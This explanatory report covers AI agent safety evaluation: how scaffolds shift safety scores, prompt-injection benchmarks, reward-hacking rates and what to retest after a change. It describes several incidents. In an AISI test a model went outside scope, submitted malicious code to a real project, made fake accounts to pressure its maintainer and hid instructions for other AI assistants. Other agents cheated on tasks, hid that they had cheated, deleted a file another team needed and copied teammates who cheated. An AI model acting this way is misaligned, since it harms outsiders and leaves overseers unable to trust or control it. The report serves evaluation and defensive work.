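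The outputs also differ, because a model answering a questionnaire chooses between options that someone else wrote, whereas the agent writes commands that the scaffold carries out. A questionnaire might ask the literature-review agent's planner whether it would use someone else's login to read a paywalled paper. During a real task, the planner may instead reach a login page after 40 steps, with a saved password available, an instruction to be thorough, and no option labelled as dishonest.

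This argument shows that answers and actions could differ, but not how often they do or in which direction. For example, a model that said it would copy itself might never notice the opportunity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their case is preliminary and that the question is empirical.

### The model that attacked anyway

Some of the best evidence comes from a test that went wrong in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

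In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test. It created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's October account, describes a replay of this run. During long tasks, the scaffold periodically replaces the model's context with a summary of its work. The researchers took a summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. From each edited summary, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test. A simulator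 without internet access generated the tool results.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it carried on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

These replays test the link between answers and actions more directly than most questionnaires can. The model had the same summary in both conditions, so missing details in a questionnaire can't explain the gap. However, the researchers asked the model whether an attack would be harmful, not whether it would carry one out. The replays therefore show that its stated judgement didn't determine its actions, but not how well it would predict them. In Sinha's experiment, which did test prediction, the agent forecast its own compliance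 only slightly better than chance.

The size of the gap depended on the question asked. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of them. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

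The models considered possible harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. Mythos 5 often justified its attack with bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. These arguments could mislead a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, because they appear to explain why the attack is harmless.

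The replays all start from one run that the researchers chose because it had gone badly, so the attack rates don't estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack in general. AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios and found that other models made similar unsanctioned attacks in a range of them.

Questioning models after a run does not reliably reveal cheating either. *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) reports that in AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned later, models often did not admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

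### What a scaffold does to a safety score

To find out whether a scaffold leaves the task unchanged, a researcher can give the same model the same questions with and without one. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, did this with six models and 60,112 scored responses, after fixing the main hypotheses in advance. The questions came from four benchmarks:

- BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes
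- TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions
- a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe requests and accepts harmless ones
- a sycophancy test, in which users state their views and the model has to resist simply agreeing

Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model could reason and call simple tools for up to five rounds. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the original could revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split each question into smaller ones, answered them separately, and combined the results.

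Models gave safe responses 75.9% of the time when they answered directly, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with a critic. Gringras decided beforehand to treat an average change of less than two percentage points as negligible, and the changes with ReAct and the critic were both below that threshold. Map-reduce lowered the rate to 68.6%, a fall of 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe response for every 14 questions.

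Most of the questions were multiple choice, and much of this fall occurred because the model usually dropped the options when it wrote the smaller questions. Suppose a question asks what happens to people who crack their knuckles, and one option is "nothing in particular". A worker that receives only "What are the health effects of cracking your knuckles?" may assume that there are some. The final step sees the original question and its options, but it also sees the worker's misleading answer.

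Gringras tested this explanation by adding the missing options to every worker's prompt for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. This recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none of Llama 4's 7.5-point loss. The new prompts also told workers to consider the options, so some of the recovery may have come from that instruction rather than from seeing the options.

The format of a question can matter more than the scaffold. In a separate experiment with five models, removing the answer options raised the share of non-sycophantic answers from 33.7% to 53.3% overall, and from 42.1% to 75.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the difference may come from the marking, because software marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones. To interpret a sycophancy score, a developer therefore needs to know the question format and the marking method.

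### Small averages and large changes

The averages conceal large differences between models. This table shows how each scaffold changed the share of safe responses, in percentage points:

| Model | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
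| Mistral Large 2 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | – |
| All models | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 | +0.4 |

On the sycophancy test, map-reduce made Opus 4.6 much worse and Llama 4 much better, and the two changes nearly cancelled in the average. If half of all models gained ten points and half lost ten, the average change would be exactly zero, and testing more questions would only make that estimate more precise. Yet whichever model a developer deployed would be ten points better or worse.

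Changes can also cancel between benchmarks. The critic had a negligible average effect, yet it lowered GPT-5.2's score on BBQ by 11.9 points and DeepSeek's by 9.6. Changes can cancel within one benchmark too. Some BBQ questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct response is that the answer can't be determined. The critic raised accuracy on these from 96.8% to 98.6%, but accuracy on questions that did contain the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%.

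One likely reason is that the critic's prompt told it to look for bias, which may have made the models too reluctant to commit to an answer. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of model calls the same and changed only the instructions. The strongest instruction to check for bias lowered accuracy on BBQ for all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points. A similar instruction about misconceptions raised accuracy on TruthfulQA for all six, by up to 18.7 points. Adding one sentence to a reviewer's prompt could therefore change a safety score more than adding several model calls.

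An average score can also improve while a model becomes less safe. Map-reduce raised the average score on XSTest and OR-Bench by 8.4 points. GPT-5.2 improved partly because it refused fewer harmless requests, 37.1% instead of 57.1%. But with map-reduce, Llama 4 refused only 83.2% of unsafe requests, down from 94.4%.

Gringras tried to explain why Opus became more sycophantic and Llama less. Models gave sycophantic answers 74.6% of the time when their smaller questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, and 60.3% when they didn't. Opus included such details in about half of cases and Llama in about a quarter. This is only a correlation. Llama also had more room to improve, since it resisted sycophancy just 11% of the time when answering directly.

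### Why these scores say little about harmful actions

These benchmarks measure what a model writes in reply to a question. The only tools in the ReAct scaffold were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search over the question's text, and models used them in about a quarter of runs. No model could send an email, delete a file or spend money. A model could therefore get the same score with every scaffold and still leak a confidential file once it had the means.

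A lower safety score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is more dangerous, either. In 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice responses under map-reduce, the scoring software couldn't identify an answer and counted the response as unsafe. Unreadable answers are still a problem for users, but a different problem from biased answers.

The models date from February 2026, and Gringras used simple scaffolds rather than commercial ones. Opus 4.6 helped to build the test software, but map-reduce still showed a fall of 5.6 points when that model was left out of the analysis. The study is strong evidence that safety scores don't automatically carry over from a model to a pipeline. To find out whether a pipeline does harm, researchers need tests in which it has the opportunity to do harm.

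### Attacks on agents with real permissions

*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with access to files, email, web pages and code execution. In each of its 120 cases, the agent works in a realistic workplace in one of five fields, such as finance or law, over a conversation of up to 64 turns. After more than 40 turns of ordinary work, the agent encounters an attacker's text in an email, a web page or a skill file (a file of instructions for doing a task). The attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the harmful action. The test software intercepts anything the agent tries to send outside.

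Attacks succeeded in 40.0% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of five models, and in 75.0% against GPT-5.1. Sonnet never forwarded login details or carried out destructive actions, but it leaked data in 65% of the cases designed to cause a leak. Its overall attack success rate of 40% therefore doesn't describe its behaviour on either kind of task.

Wei and colleagues also ran Sonnet in three agent frameworks, which are ready-made scaffolds:

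| Framework | Skill file | Email | Web page | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |
| Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |

They conclude that safety is a property of the combination of model and framework. That is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for it. The percentages for NemoClaw and Nanobot are consistent with 72 cases each, not 120. With so few cases, a difference of 8.6 points could easily be due to chance, though the difference between models is much too large to be explained that way.

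In a smaller comparison of only three cases, Sonnet checked other sources when a web page gave it an instruction, but accepted similar material when the page presented it as a fact. If the pattern is general, a page read by the literature-review agent might fail if it ordered the planner to report a false vaccination rate, but succeed if it simply stated the false rate.

### Agents that skip a step

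An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in three commercial or widely used frameworks, on 580 tasks such as managing a calendar or answering customers. About a third of the tasks included a complication, such as a tool error, missing data or planted instructions. To pass, an agent had to give a correct answer and make the right tool calls in the right order.

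The best combination of model and framework scored 74.8 out of 100. The stronger models failed mostly by leaving out a required call, such as checking for conflicts before adding a meeting. A questionnaire can't reveal these mistakes because it gives the model no tools to call. But many of them would be inconvenient rather than dangerous, so the score measures reliability more than safety.

Naik and colleagues also tried guardrails, which check each proposed tool call before the scaffold runs it, then let it through, block it or tell the agent what to correct. The guardrails fixed 19.9% of failures and had a false-positive rate of 0.5%. They beat a safety instruction in the prompt by 2.8 to 7.7 points, depending on the model. Like penalties based on the execution record, they need no access to the model's internals.

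The benchmark calls for some caution because seven of its eight authors work for Vectara, which makes one of the three frameworks, and because Claude Sonnet 4.5 both generated the tasks and graded the results. However, the model's grades agreed with human grades in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

### How often current agents cheat

The models in those two benchmarks are now old. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which gives results for the newest models. Its reward-hacking test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using.

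The tracker's summary page gives the rates for the latest OpenAI and Google models. A news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives others:

| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
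| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These differences are large enough to guide a developer's choice of model, but a rate near zero doesn't mean cheating will be rare in every task. The figures are averages over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A developer whose task resembled that scenario would see cheating nearly every time.

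Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but this also makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Cheating can also be hard to recognise. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that both human inspectors and language-model judges can be unreliable, and instead plants opportunities to cheat in the tasks so that software can detect cheating automatically. Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested, as Opus 5.5 may have done in AISI's replays.

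An agent's teammates can change its behaviour too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing that a teammate had. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% did even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A low cheating rate for a single agent may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in a team that shares its work.

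### What to test again after a change

If a developer changes only the scaffold, the model's own test scores still stand, because the model is the same. The results for the pipeline may not. If the developer changes the model, they need to repeat both kinds of test. Which tests matter most depends on the change:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A component's model or weights | The model's own safety tests, then all tests of the pipeline's actions |
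| A prompt | The behaviour that the prompt is meant to change, and related behaviour it might disturb |
| How the scaffold divides work or shortens context | Complete tasks, with a check of the log to see what each component received |
| A new tool or permission | Misuse of that tool, its combination with existing tools, and attacks through the text it returns |
| Another agent or a shared memory | The whole team, including cases where one member cheats or makes a mistake |
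| A guardrail or monitor | Missed violations and false alarms on complete runs |

Prompts are easy to overlook because changing one takes seconds. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. The 1,518 runs work out to one attempt per model at each task with each prompt, so some of those increases may be chance. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. A developer who retested only for web searches would have overestimated the new prompt's effect.

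Adding email to the literature-review agent would require new tests, even if the planner, the writer and their prompts stayed the same. The developer would need to check whether a hostile web page could make the planner send private notes to a stranger. Earlier tests couldn't have shown this, because the agent had no way to send anything.

The writer is harder to track because its owner may update the model behind the API. The developer can request a fixed version if the owner offers one, or otherwise run the same small set of tasks at regular intervals and retest fully if the results change.

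The number of runs limits what a retest can show. Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 1% takes 299 independent runs without a violation. Detecting a change in an ordinary benchmark score also takes many cases. Gringras calculated that 500 cases per version give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 5.8 percentage points from a score of 90%.

Some harms are too serious to accept even at a 1% rate. For those, the developer should remove the relevant permission or require a person's approval instead of relying on more tests. The tests also need simulated inboxes and no live internet. In a July test of what Mythos 5 could do, AISI deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and the test led to an attack on people outside it.
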